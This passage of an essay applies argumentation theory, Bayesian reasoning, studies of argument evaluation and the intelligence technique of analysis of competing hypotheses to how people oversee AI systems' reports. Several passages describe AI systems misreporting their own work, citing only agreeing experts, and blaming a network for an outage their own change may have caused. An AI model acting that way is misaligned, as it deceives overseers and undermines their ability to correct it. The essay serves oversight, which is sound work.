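Pinto raised the further difficulty that authors can often answer a question without adding anything. Godden and Walton illustrate this with practical reasoning, the scheme in which someone argues for an action because it serves a goal. One of its critical questions is whether there are other ways to reach the goal. The author can restore the argument just by replying that no others come to mind. To get further, the questioner has to name an alternative. Godden and Walton conclude that people can ask a critical question in a weak sense, to probe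 an argument, or in a strong sense, as an objection. An objection implies a claim, which the questioner has to support.

This is a serious problem for overseers, because a language model can easily produce a plausible reply to almost any question. If a fluent reply were enough to restore an argument, questioning would achieve little. Indeed, people who questioned a single AI advocate in the consultancy experiments became no more accurate. An overseer therefore needs to decide in advance what counts as an answer. For example, the overseer should accept a log of every run, but not the mere claim that "the results were stable across runs".

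The rule about trustworthiness comes from disputes between people, who usually presume each other honest. It doesn't require overseers to presume the same of AI systems. Studies have shown that some of these systems misreport their own work, which is the kind of evidence the rule requires. So an overseer can reasonably ask for proof that an agent read its sources, even without a specific reason to suspect that agent.

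Lumer thinks burdens of proof are irrelevant to whether an argument is good. People can judge a dead author's argument although the author can't reply, and a bad argument doesn't become better because its listener is easily satisfied. If a questioner exposes an error in a premise, the error was there before anyone asked. On this view, an exchange of questions and answers can reveal whether an argument is sound but can't make it so. Many overseers read reports alone, with nobody to question. Lumer's view suits them better than the burden-of-proof account because they can ask themselves the critical questions and look for the answers.

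### When every answer is satisfactory

Blair asked how to decide which critical questions belong to a scheme and when the list is complete. Godden and Walton answered by tying the questions to a general standard for arguments. A good argument has acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and give sufficient reason to believe it. A critical question belongs on the list if it tests for a common way arguments fail this standard. For example, the opinion question tests whether the minor premise is acceptable, and the backup evidence question tests whether the expert's word gives sufficient reason to believe the conclusion.

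Satisfactory answers to all the questions don't guarantee a good argument, because the list covers only common failures. In Godden and Walton's terms, the conditions are individually necessary but not jointly sufficient. Suppose the warehouse dated from 1995, Moreau had no ties to any installer and every other engineer agreed with her. All six answers would be satisfactory, but a leak might still have rusted the beams. None of the six questions would reveal this, because they are about the expert rather than the condition of the roof.

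The questions are "necessary" only in the sense that the argument must hold up if someone asks any of them, so nobody has to ask them all every time. Godden and Walton allow people to skip questions for practical reasons, such as when a point matters little or they have a stronger objection. An overseer who has only an afternoon to review forty pages will have to skip most of the questions for lack of time.

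The same overseer also needs to know when to stop, since every answer invites further questions. Godden and Walton reply that people can settle a defeasible argument only relative to the information they have, never for good, and that questioning on a point ends when one side can't meet its burden of proof. This is reasonable as theory, but it doesn't tell an overseer which question to ask first or how much time to spend on it.

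### Do the schemes deserve any authority?

Walton holds that if an argument fits an appropriate scheme, anyone who accepts its premises should also accept its conclusion, at least provisionally. Pinto objects that many arguments fit a scheme but give no reason to believe their conclusions, because a premise is unacceptable or the generalisation behind the argument doesn't hold. So fitting a scheme can't be what makes an argument good, and people have to justify each use of a scheme separately.

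Godden and Walton reply that the same reasoning would count against formal logic. "All metals float; iron is a metal; so iron floats" has a valid form, but it gives no reason to believe iron floats. If bad instances took away a scheme's authority, they would take away the authority of valid forms too. But Godden and Walton acknowledge that Pinto seems willing to accept this consequence, so their reply doesn't settle the matter.

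The dispute would matter to an overseer mainly if they recognised a scheme in a report and treated that as a reason to accept the conclusion. Both sides agree that an argument can fit a scheme and still be bad. Pinto also values the critical questions, because they show where someone might find evidence against an argument.

Lumer makes the more sweeping criticism that the schemes are "neither effective nor truly justified". For Lumer, a scheme is effective if it leads people to justified and acceptable beliefs, and it is justified if someone has shown that it does so. Lumer counts 79 of the 104 schemes as failures because their premises could all be true without making the conclusion acceptable, and sees no easy way to repair 57 of these. The collection is also too long to learn comfortably, but Lumer estimates that it covers less than 1% of the schemes that theorists could write in the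 same style. Lumer compares learning it to learning a language by memorising whole sentences instead of vocabulary and grammar.

Argument from position to know illustrates the complaint. Two of its three critical questions are only about whether the premises are true. The third, whether the source is honest, could be added as a premise. All three questions would then be about the truth of the premises, and the scheme still wouldn't show how strongly those premises support the conclusion, even though honest, well-placed sources are sometimes wrong.

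Walton and Giovanni Sartor had offered a defence in 2013, arguing that listening to experts is a good policy because expertise tends to produce true beliefs, people usually say what they believe, and choices based on true beliefs usually turn out well. Lumer agrees that this goes in the right direction but considers it only a sketch that covers a single scheme. A full version would need other kinds of argument, such as probabilistic ones, which the 2008 collection doesn't contain.

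Lumer's charge of ineffectiveness rests on philosophical analysis of the schemes, partly using criteria from Lumer's own rival theory. Lumer did not test whether people who use the questions reach better verdicts. Lumer even grants that well-chosen critical questions help readers examine an argument's typical weak points, which is mainly what an overseer would want them for. But part of the criticism does apply to overseers. An overseer who discovers that a solar installer pays Moreau knows that this counts against the argument, but can't tell from the scheme or its questions how much.

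### Measuring how much an answer matters

Lumer proposes replacing such schemes with arguments about probability. For argument from position to know, Lumer adds the premises that honest people who speak within their competence are right about 95% of the time and that the reader has no better information. The conclusion is then that the claim is very probably true.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it possible to work out what each answer is worth. It is simplest in terms of odds:

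odds after the assertion = odds before × (chance that E asserts A if A is true ÷ chance that E asserts A if A is false)

Suppose the overseer starts with no view about whether the roof can carry the panels, which means a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Moreau would call the roof strong enough 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. Dividing 90 by 10 gives 9, so Moreau's endorsement raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability to 0.9. Then the overseer learns about the payments and judges that someone in Moreau's position would endorse a false claim 60% of the time. Dividing 90 by 60 gives 1.5, so the same endorsement raises the odds only to 3 to 2 and the probability only to 0.6.

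| How the overseer sees the source | Asserts A if true | Asserts A if false | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Slightly doubtful | 90% | 20% | 0.82 |
| Very doubtful | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Would say it anyway | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |

On this reading, a critical question tests whether the two percentages are right. The answers can strengthen or weaken the argument by degrees, so the overseer doesn't have to accept it fully or reject it outright. Even a very doubtful source provides a little support, unless they would make the same claim whether or not it was true.

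In the same calculation, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.82 if Moreau became ten percentage points more likely to endorse a false claim, but only to 0.89 if she became ten points less likely to endorse a true one. So when a source seems reliable, it is usually more useful to ask whether they would have said the same thing if it were false than whether they might have overlooked the truth.

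Objections work the same way: each should count only to the extent that it applies more often to flawed reports than to sound ones.

The overseer's initial belief also matters. An overseer who thought an old roof had only a 20% chance of being strong enough should raise that to 69% after hearing from a reliable Moreau, but only to 27% if Moreau's reliability is very doubtful. None of the six critical questions concerns how plausible the claim was to begin with, although the consistency question comes close.

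Walton rejected probabilities for arguments of this kind. He argued that if one expert's word makes a claim 90% likely and another expert denies it, the claim and its opposite would both be 90% likely, which is impossible. Lumer replies that people have to reason from all their information at once. If two equally reliable, independent experts contradict each other, their opinions cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. If they agree, it rises to about 99%. But if the second expert is only repeating the first, it stays at 90%, so an overseer who asks whether other experts agree should also ask where those experts got their opinions.

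Probabilities also help when the list of questions is incomplete. The 10% chance that Moreau endorses a false claim can allow for rusted beams and other failures that nobody has thought to list, so the overseer doesn't need a separate question for each.

Overseers rarely know these percentages. Nobody has measured how often an engineer in Moreau's position endorses false claims, so 60% is a guess. But an overseer can try a range of figures. Figures from 10% to 60% give probabilities from 0.9 down to 0.6, which may be enough to show that the roof needs an inspection.

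An AI system can distort the figures further by choosing which experts to cite. Suppose the claim about the roof is false, and ten independent engineers each have a 10% chance of endorsing it. A system that searches through all ten and cites whoever agrees has about a 65% chance of finding at least one supporter. If the claim is true, the system is almost certain to find one. A single favourable quotation therefore raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to only about 0.61, even though the engineer is honest and fully qualified. Asking the consistency question could uncover the other nine engineers, but only if the overseer looks beyond the experts the system cited.

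## What changes when people are taught or prompted to ask critical questions

A list of critical questions can only help overseers who wouldn't have asked those questions anyway, so how much it can help depends on what untrained people already look for in an argument and how reliably they look for it.

### Criteria that untrained people already use

Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, interviewed 108 people in the Netherlands who had never studied argumentation. Of these, 24 were university students and the rest were visitors to a public library. Participants imagined applying to be a minister's speechwriter and having to show that they could tell strong arguments from weak ones. Each participant worked with one argument scheme. They first made up a strong and a weak argument for a claim, then ranked five to seven ready-made arguments for a different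 claim, and explained their choices. The interviewers asked how good the arguments were, not whether participants agreed with the claims.

Most explanations resembled the questions that theorists recommend. One argument for nuclear energy cited three famous footballers, and a participant objected that they were known for football, not for knowledge of energy. Another participant trusted a professor of nuclear physics because he had no stake in the industry. Of the 24 people who judged appeals to authority, 13 also asked whether the source was up to date, for example when an argument quoted Robert Oppenheimer from the early 1950s. None of Walton's six questions for expert opinion directly covers how current a source is.

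Nearly everyone who judged analogies looked for relevant similarities and differences. For the other four schemes, the table compares criteria that most participants used with one that fewer used.

| Scheme | Used by most | Used by fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | expertise (24 of 24), trustworthiness (22) | consistency with outside information (2) |
| Example | relevance of the example (17 of 20) | whether the example is typical (3) |
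| Cause to effect | whether the cause is sufficient (19 of 20) | relevance of the cause (7) |
| Consequences | desirability of the effect (22 of 22), effectiveness of the action (20) | costs and disadvantages (6) |

A list of questions would probably help most in the right-hand column. Suppose an AI system reports that it moved a company's payroll records to new software without errors, and concludes that it can be trusted with the customer records too. Most people would check that the example is relevant, but fewer would ask whether it is typical, which is one of Walton's questions for this scheme. Those who didn't ask might not find out that the payroll records were unusually tidy and a tenth the size of the customer records.

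People may know a criterion without mentioning it. Schellens and colleagues point out that participants who had found one reason to rank an argument low had no need to look for another. Stopping there is an efficient way to reject an argument, since one serious flaw is enough, but accepting an argument after one check is unreliable because it may fail a later one.

The interviews may also make people look more discerning than they usually are. Participants compared several arguments for the same claim, some of them far-fetched, whereas an overseer rarely sees a stronger and a weaker version of an argument side by side. The researchers also had to infer the criteria from loose remarks, such as counting "he doesn't have a clue" as a comment on expertise. They acknowledge that they may have been inclined to find criteria specific to each scheme.

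Participants did worse in an earlier Dutch study. In 1997 Bart Garssen collected secondary-school pupils' critical comments on arguments and checked how many matched the critical questions for the type of argument. The share was 31.7% for analogies, 11.0% for causal arguments and 5.9% for symptomatic arguments, in which one thing is taken as a sign of another. With these results in mind, Schellens and colleagues interviewed adults instead of giving pupils a written task, and they used more concrete schemes. Any of these changes could explain why their participants did better.

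Some people can sense that an argument is bad without being able to explain why. Frans van Eemeren and colleagues ran more than twenty experiments in which participants almost always judged fallacious moves in a discussion to be less reasonable than sound ones. But when the researchers asked pupils aged 15 to 17 to write down their reasons, many left the question blank. An overseer who only vaguely senses that something is wrong can reject a report, but doesn't know what further evidence to ask for. A critical question could help the overseer identify what is missing.

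### Knowing a criterion and applying it

People who can name a criterion in an interview don't necessarily apply it when they decide what to believe. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, had 235 untrained participants rate how far they accepted 30 claims, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or consequences. The researchers wrote some of the arguments to break one of the criteria for their type. Participants were sensitive to most of these violations, but not all. Hoeken, Ester Šorm and Schellens (2014) did a similar study of arguments about how likely a consequence was. People were less willing to accept a claim if its source was untrustworthy, if the examples were too few or irrelevant, or if the cause was irrelevant or insufficient to bring about the effect.

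Surprisingly, according to Schellens and colleagues' review of both experiments, lowering a source's expertise or the effectiveness of a proposed action did not always make the claim less acceptable. Yet all 24 participants in the interviews about authority had mentioned expertise, and 20 of the 22 in those about consequences had mentioned effectiveness. The researchers suspect that the differences they wrote into the arguments were too subtle to notice. Alternatively, people may know they should check an expert's field but often not do it unless asked. In that case, even a question everybody already knows could be worth putting on a list.

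Some evidence supports this second explanation. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, a 2026 conference paper, cites a 1996 study by Shaw as evidence that students often rely on intuition or prior beliefs instead of examining how well the reasons support the claim. Shaw also found that people could examine this link when specifically asked to. A prompt might therefore bring out an ability that people have but rarely use.

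Some groups are also more sensitive to these criteria than others. In a study of 237 Americans and 231 Britons, the British participants were more accepting of claims backed by better arguments, but the Americans were not.

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured how far people accepted a claim, but not whether their verdicts were correct. Trusting a biased expert less is sensible, but it can lead people to reject a true claim.

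### Tougher standards for the other side

People also apply the criteria selectively. In a Dutch experiment, 40 people prepared to argue either for or against ethnically mixed schools in a debate. They all received the same 16 arguments, some strong and some weak, and thought aloud as they read. They used their criteria to build up the arguments for their assigned side and disqualify the arguments against it, so knowing the criteria helped them defend that side but didn't make them impartial.

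In one experiment, 249 British residents classified 48 short arguments as strong or weak. The arguments concerned the death penalty, compensation for victims of online fraud, and climate policy, and half of them met the criteria for their scheme while half broke them. Participants were right 81% of the time when the correct classification suited their own opinion, as with a strong argument for their side, but only 47% of the time when it went against their opinion, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

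Participants were better at recognising weak arguments for their own side as weak (58%) than strong arguments for the other side as strong (36%). A longer list of possible objections would do little to help people recognise strong opposing arguments, and could make it harder by giving them more reasons to dismiss arguments they dislike. Unusually, the experiment counted correct judgments of both sound and flawed arguments, although "correct" here refers to agreement with the theorists' criteria, not to whether the claim itself was true.

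In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann directly compared how beliefs and argument quality influence people's ratings of arguments. Participants gave their opinions on eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated arguments about them. Good arguments offered strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones had flaws such as restating the claim or appealing to popularity or tradition. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that people rated the good arguments higher, but that agreeing with an argument affected the rating about three times as much as its quality did. It made no difference whether people stated their opinions before or after rating the arguments.

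In the last of three experiments, some of the bad arguments gave evidence on both sides and then drew a one-sided conclusion. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, but each camp still rated its own version higher.

An overseer with no political views about a training method may still want a product to launch on time or distrust a particular developer. A fixed list of questions has one advantage here over general knowledge of what makes arguments good, because an overseer who has to ask the same questions about every report can't reserve the hard ones for unwelcome conclusions. But the list doesn't stop the overseer from being generous about what counts as a satisfactory answer.

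More thinking won't necessarily correct the bias either. Bence Bago and colleagues found in 2023 that people who could deliberate about texts on climate change judged them more in line with their existing beliefs than people whose deliberation was restricted. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them for 20 minutes. A procedure that only makes people think for longer may therefore give them time to find reasons for what they already believe.

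### Quick ratings and considered ones

A procedure that slows people down has an obvious advantage if quick impressions ignore the quality of an argument. *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* (Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken, 2022) compared quick and considered ratings of the same arguments. The 121 participants read arguments for modest policy proposals, and the researchers varied how desirable the promised consequence was and how good the evidence for it was. For example, a subsidy for eco-friendly washing machines would reduce water bills either significantly or slightly, according to either a committee of the European Parliament or a washing-machine manufacturer.

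Each participant did three tasks with different sets of eight arguments. They first rated how much they agreed with the proposals. Then they sorted arguments into strong and weak as fast as they could, with 100 seconds for the whole set. Finally, they rated arguments without time pressure by answering eight questions about each.

Both quick and considered ratings were higher for arguments with better evidence. Under time pressure, people called 61% of the arguments with better evidence strong, compared with 54% of those with worse evidence. Without time pressure, they gave the two kinds average scores of 4.27 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale. But an argument's quick ratings were unrelated to its considered ratings, and only the considered ratings predicted how far people agreed with the proposal. Hornikx and colleagues conclude that they hadn't found a valid way to measure intuitive judgments.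 Only about five people rated each argument in each way, so chance variation could easily have hidden a real relationship.

This leaves the comparison between intuition and reflection unsettled. People in the experiment also gave higher ratings to arguments with better evidence or more desirable consequences, but these arguments didn't significantly increase agreement with the proposals. Average agreement was between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 7 for every version. A questioning procedure could likewise improve how overseers rate the individual arguments in a report without changing their final verdict.

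The response times of the 249 British participants are another reason to doubt that speed is the main problem. When an argument's strength conflicted with their opinions, their correct answers took a median of 4.9 seconds and their wrong answers 4.8. Their mouse movements, which can reveal hesitation between two options, hardly differed either. Perhaps people have learned some of the criteria so well that they can apply them at a glance. Or they may have deliberated in both cases, defending their opinion when they answered wrongly and overcoming it when they answered correctly.

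### Teaching students to question their own essays

Classroom experiments come closer to testing critical questions as a remedy, because teachers or researchers gave the questions to some students and not to others. In the experiments below, nobody judged AI-written arguments or had their verdicts marked right or wrong, so the relevance to overseers can only be inferred.

Without teaching, students rarely ask critical questions about their own arguments. *Douglas Walton's Contributions in Education* (Rapanta, 2022) describes a study by Ralph Ferretti and colleagues of essays on whether students should have more homework. Most of the young writers argued from consequences, a suitable scheme for a policy question, but they largely failed to address the scheme's critical questions, and their essays were not very persuasive.

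Song and Ferretti (2013), in *Teaching critical questions about argumentation through the revising process*, studied college students who were writing essays about controversial topics. One group learned to revise their essays by asking and answering the critical questions for arguments from consequences and from example. A second group learned to use argumentation schemes to support their position, but not the critical questions. A third group learned neither. The group that learned the critical questions wrote better essays than the other two, with more counterarguments, alternative standpoints and rebuttals.

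The second group shows that knowing the schemes wasn't enough to produce the gain, which a simple comparison with untaught students couldn't have shown. But Song and Ferretti measured the first of the four outcomes, the number of objections, along with essay quality. They interpret the results as greater sensitivity to other perspectives, which would also be relevant to bias. However, a student can mention an opposing view without giving it any weight, and the measures don't show whether anyone reached a better-supported conclusion.

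The students were also questioning their own work. A writer who asks "is my example typical?" often knows where the example came from and what she left out, but an overseer who asks this about an AI system's report has to find these things out, which may be the harder part of the job.

A later experiment tested whether students would keep asking the questions after the prompts were removed. In *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments*, Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues (2018) worked with three classes of an undergraduate seminar. The students prepared for discussions of social issues, such as drug legalisation, by filling in a V-shaped diagram. They wrote the arguments for each side along the two arms, and a paragraph at the bottom that weighed both sides and supported a conclusion. Two classes used a diagram that included a box of critical questions for arguments from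 consequences, while the third used the same diagram without the box.

Over time, the students with the box wrote more refutations related to the critical questions than those without it. They also did so in an in-class essay without prompts. The effect didn't extend to a course paper on whistleblowing, although the students who'd had the box mentioned moral principles explicitly more often in that paper.

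The comparison is well chosen because the third class had everything except the questions. But with only three classes, a difference in teaching or in the students could look like an effect of the box. The outcome was again a count of objections, this time of the kind the questions prompted students to raise.

Nussbaum and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that students gradually form a mental pattern for weighing arguments, which they can then use automatically. The failure with the course paper might mean that the pattern was still weak or that the questions didn't suit the subject. The argument that employees have a duty to report fraud relies on a principle, so asking how likely or desirable a consequence is hardly tests it.

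These two explanations suggest different advice for overseers. If people forget the questions when the prompts disappear, an organisation can keep the list on the screen. If the questions don't fit the argument, a permanent list won't help, and the overseer needs to recognise that a new report requires a different scheme.

People can also complete a list of critical questions and appear to weigh the arguments without doing so. Rapanta describes an earlier experiment in which Michael Nussbaum and Ordene Edwards gave students a table of critical questions with a checklist for each side. Some students weighed the sides or combined them, but others only restated or amplified the argument they already thought strongest. An organisation that only checked whether its overseers had filled in the form wouldn't know whether they had weighed the arguments.

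According to Rapanta, teachers have used critical questions mostly to help students write two-sided essays, and more research is needed on classroom discussion and on how critical questions compare with other kinds. In one such comparison, twelve groups of history students learned argumentation schemes and asked critical questions during their discussions, while twelve other groups studied the same materials and discussed a traditional set of questions. The first groups did better on historical content knowledge, which makes it less likely that any set of questions would have worked equally well. Content knowledge also has right and wrong answers, unlike essays about drug policy, but the result doesn't show whether the students judged historical arguments correctly.

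### Practice at finding flaws

Overseers mostly evaluate arguments made by other people or by an AI system, and one experiment tested a similar task. Song, Chao and Attali (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of a Scaffolding Design on Students' Argument Critique Skills*, asked 472 American pupils in grades 7 and 8 to explain what was wrong with the arguments in a letter to a newspaper. There were two letters, one about whether to ban advertising aimed at children and the other about whether to pay pupils for good grades.

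Before writing their first critique, two-thirds of the pupils did a short multiple-choice exercise on the same topic. In five of its seven questions, they read a flawed argument and picked the correct explanation of the flaw. The other two questions were about wording a critique. Half of the pupils who did the exercise then saw the correct answers. After the first critique, everyone wrote a second one on the other topic, without an exercise. Several raters scored each critique from 0 to 4, and the table gives the average scores.

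| | No exercise | Exercise | Exercise and correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critique, on advertising | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| First critique, on paying for grades | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Second critique, on paying for grades | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Second critique, on advertising | 1.44 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

On the first critique about advertising, pupils who did the exercise without seeing the answers scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had no exercise. The exercise made no significant difference to the first critique about paying for grades or to either of the second critiques. Pupils who had practised on the grades topic did no better on advertising than those who hadn't practised at all, even though an exercise could help on that topic.

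These pupils practised recognising flaws and didn't learn critical questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about the questions. The teaching was also light, with only a few multiple-choice items in a single lesson. Still, the scoring is closer to the fourth outcome, correct verdicts, than a count of objections would be. Pupils had to identify most of the major problems in the letter to get a high score, and they lost marks for misreading it. But they were told that there were problems to find, so the task couldn't show whether they would have criticised a sound argument too.

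Many pupils noticed a problem but couldn't explain it. One wrote that advertising "may or may not bring families together", without pointing out that the letter had generalised from a single example. The multiple-choice exercise didn't require pupils to write their own explanations, and those who saw the correct answers weren't told why they were correct. Song and colleagues suggest that future exercises should explain the flaws and have pupils practise asking critical questions.

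They also offer two reasons why the exercise failed on the second topic. First, many pupils liked the idea of being paid for good grades, so they tended to endorse the letter instead of criticising it. Second, the advertising letter contained several kinds of error, much like the exercise, while the letter about grades relied mainly on one, the assumption that because two things had gone together, one had caused the other. To criticise it well, pupils had to think of other factors that could have improved the grades.

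Walton gives three critical questions for arguments that infer a cause from a correlation: whether the correlation is real, whether there is any reason to think it is more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor could be causing both things. The second question would have suited GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up, where reruns had inflated the scores. General practice at finding flaws didn't help the pupils with this type of argument, and the experiment didn't test whether these three questions would have.

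## How intelligence analysts' structured techniques work

Critical questions only apply to an existing argument, but intelligence analysts often start without one. They have fragments of evidence and several explanations that might fit, and their agencies teach them structured analytic techniques for deciding which to believe. An overseer has a similar task when an AI system explains why something went wrong, because the system's explanation is only one of several that could fit the facts.

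### Why agencies adopted the techniques

*Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* traces devil's advocacy, one of the structured techniques, to 1587, when the Vatican appointed an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood. But intelligence agencies long treated such techniques as optional, and analysts relied mainly on their knowledge of a subject. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 US law made structured techniques compulsory, and Britain and other countries introduced similar reforms.

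*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) lists the main biases that the techniques are meant to reduce. One is mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave like one's own. Someone overseeing an AI system makes a similar mistake by assuming that it would mention whatever an honest colleague would. The techniques also leave a record of the analyst's steps, so a reader can see how the analyst reached a conclusion and dispute a particular point.

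The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) groups 12 techniques into three families in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and reasoning explicit. Contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques, such as structured brainstorming, help analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise miss.

The key assumptions check is a diagnostic technique in which analysts write down the assumptions that guide how they interpret the evidence, then question each one. If an AI system concludes from its logs that nobody has broken into a network, this check should reveal the assumption that an intruder couldn't have altered the logs.

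In devil's advocacy, a contrarian technique, one person makes the best possible case against the group's conclusion, whether or not they believe it. An AI debater assigned to the opposing answer has a similar role, but a devil's advocate usually presents objections to the people who reached the conclusion rather than to a neutral judge.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed one of the best-known techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book, he writes that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. But often most of that evidence fits other answers equally well. A reader who checks only whether an AI report's evidence supports its conclusion can make the same mistake.

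Suppose an AI system runs an online shop's servers, and one night the shop goes down for two hours. The system reports that the hosting provider's network failed. An overseer could check this explanation with Heuer's eight steps.

The overseer begins by listing the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, because people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities alone. Heuer gives no correct number but warns that more than seven may be unmanageable. The three hypotheses here are that the provider's network failed, that the AI system caused the outage by changing a setting, and that a surge of visitors overloaded the servers.

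At this stage, the overseer shouldn't discard a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet. Heuer's example is the Indian nuclear tests of 1998. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon, but if India was hiding its preparations, analysts would have seen little anyway. Like Walton, Heuer wants anyone who argues from a lack of evidence to ask first whether they would have seen evidence if the hypothesis were true.

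In step 2, the overseer lists the evidence, including assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. In step 3, the overseer puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. In the table below, C means consistent, I means inconsistent, II means very inconsistent, and a dash means not applicable.

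| Evidence | Provider's network failed (the AI system's explanation) | AI system's own change | Surge of visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop stopped responding at 2:10 a.m. | C | C | C |
| The AI system's report blames the network | C | C | C |
| The provider recorded no fault that night | I | C | C |
| Other shops in the same data centre stayed online | I | C | C |
| The AI system changed a database setting at 2:05 a.m. | – | C | – |
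| Visitor numbers were below average | C | C | II |
| The shop recovered at 4:10 a.m. with the new setting still in place | C | I | C |
| **Inconsistency score** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

Step 4 is to remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. The remaining evidence should be diagnostic, meaning that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares non-diagnostic evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The first two rows of the table have no diagnostic value, so the overseer moves them to a separate list. One of them is the AI system's own report. However detailed and confident the report is, it has no diagnostic value if the system would have blamed the network anyway. Heuer treats a public statement by Saddam Hussein the same way in an invented example about whether Iraq would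 retaliate for an American bombing, because Saddam might say one thing and do the other. The overseer can also reword, add or merge hypotheses at this point.

In step 5, the overseer works down the columns and compares the hypotheses. According to Heuer, the one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. He gives supporting evidence much less weight because it's easy to list many facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis. The AI system's own change has a score of 1 and the other two hypotheses have 2, so the system's explanation isn't the leading one. But Heuer considers the count only a rough ranking and tells analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix.

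Heuer, Good and colleagues (2004), in *ACH0*, turned this rule into software. The program adds one point for an inconsistent item of evidence and two for a very inconsistent one, doubles the points for evidence the analyst considers weighty, and halves them for weak evidence. The rule is still in use. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a version of ACH in which the hypothesis with the least disconfirming evidence wins.

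Step 6 is to check how much the result depends on a few items. Only the last row counts against the AI system's own change, and without that row this hypothesis would score 0. If the overseer learns that the system's log is the only source for "with the new setting still in place", the row needs checking, because the system may have restored the old setting at 4:08 without recording it. At this step, Heuer recommends asking whether anyone could have manipulated the key evidence and what they would have gained.

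In the second-to-last step, the overseer reports how likely each hypothesis is, not just which is most likely, and explains why the others seem less likely. In the last step, the overseer writes down which future events would change the assessment, such as another outage right after the system next changes the settings. People find it harder to explain away an event if they said beforehand that it would matter.

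Heuer believes the procedure makes a right answer more likely, though he grants that it can't guarantee one. Experimenters have since tested that belief, but the scoring rule also has weaknesses visible without an experiment.

### Where counting departs from Bayes' theorem

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that ACH can conflict with Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. The procedure has no step for these starting probabilities, or base rates.

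For example, suppose the hosting provider's network causes 90% of the shop's outages and the AI system's changes cause the other 10%. A certain error message appears in 40% of the outages caused by the network and in 60% of those caused by the system. After a new outage, the overseer finds this message.

An overseer who uses ACH might call the message inconsistent with a network failure, because most network failures occur without it, and consistent with a change by the AI system. The network hypothesis then has one point against it and the other has none, so the overseer blames the AI system.

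Bayes' theorem gives the opposite answer. Of 100 outages, the network causes 90, and the message appears in 36 of these. The AI system causes the other 10, and the message appears in 6. So the network caused 36 of the 42 outages with the message, or about 86%. The message is evidence against the network being the cause, but it lowers that probability only from 90% to about 86%.

Expressed as odds, the same calculation starts at 9 to 1 that the culprit is the network rather than the AI system. An item like this one multiplies those odds by 40/60, or two-thirds, which makes them 6 to 1. The overseer would need six independent items of this strength before the AI system became the more likely culprit, but would reach that conclusion after one item by counting inconsistencies.

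Counting inconsistencies agrees with Bayes' theorem under special conditions, which a second scoring method in the ACH0 program illustrates. This method multiplies a hypothesis's score by 0.85 for each inconsistency, then rescales all the scores to add up to 100%. In the table above, this gives 37% for the AI system's own change and 31% for each of the others. These figures would be correct probabilities if all three hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the items were independent, and every inconsistency made an item 15% less probable than it would be under a hypothesis it fits. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies would then always be the most probable. Heuer and colleagues warn that the method isn't truly Bayesian, but the percentages are still a useful corrective, because a lead of 37% to 31% is much less impressive than an inconsistency score half as large as its rivals'.

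The rule also ignores supporting evidence. The AI system changed a setting five minutes before the outage, but this row adds nothing to any score. Suppose the system makes such a change about once every four hours. If the outage had nothing to do with the system, the chance of a change in the preceding five minutes would be about 2%. If a change caused the outage, and such faults appear within minutes, a recent change is almost certain. The evidence in this row is therefore about 50 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other two. Even if the network usually caused nine outages for every one caused by the system, this evidence alone would make the system more than five times as likely as the network to be the cause.

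Heuer distrusts supporting evidence because so much of it fits every hypothesis, but analysts have already removed such evidence in step 4. The remaining evidence may fit one hypothesis far better than the rest, and Heuer's reason for ignoring it no longer applies.

The emphasis on disproof comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Claims about particular events, such as the cause of an outage, are rarely so easy to refute, because records contain errors and unlikely things happen. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, report the objection that analysts who concentrate on disproving hypotheses may develop a "disconfirmation" bias and choose a false hypothesis.

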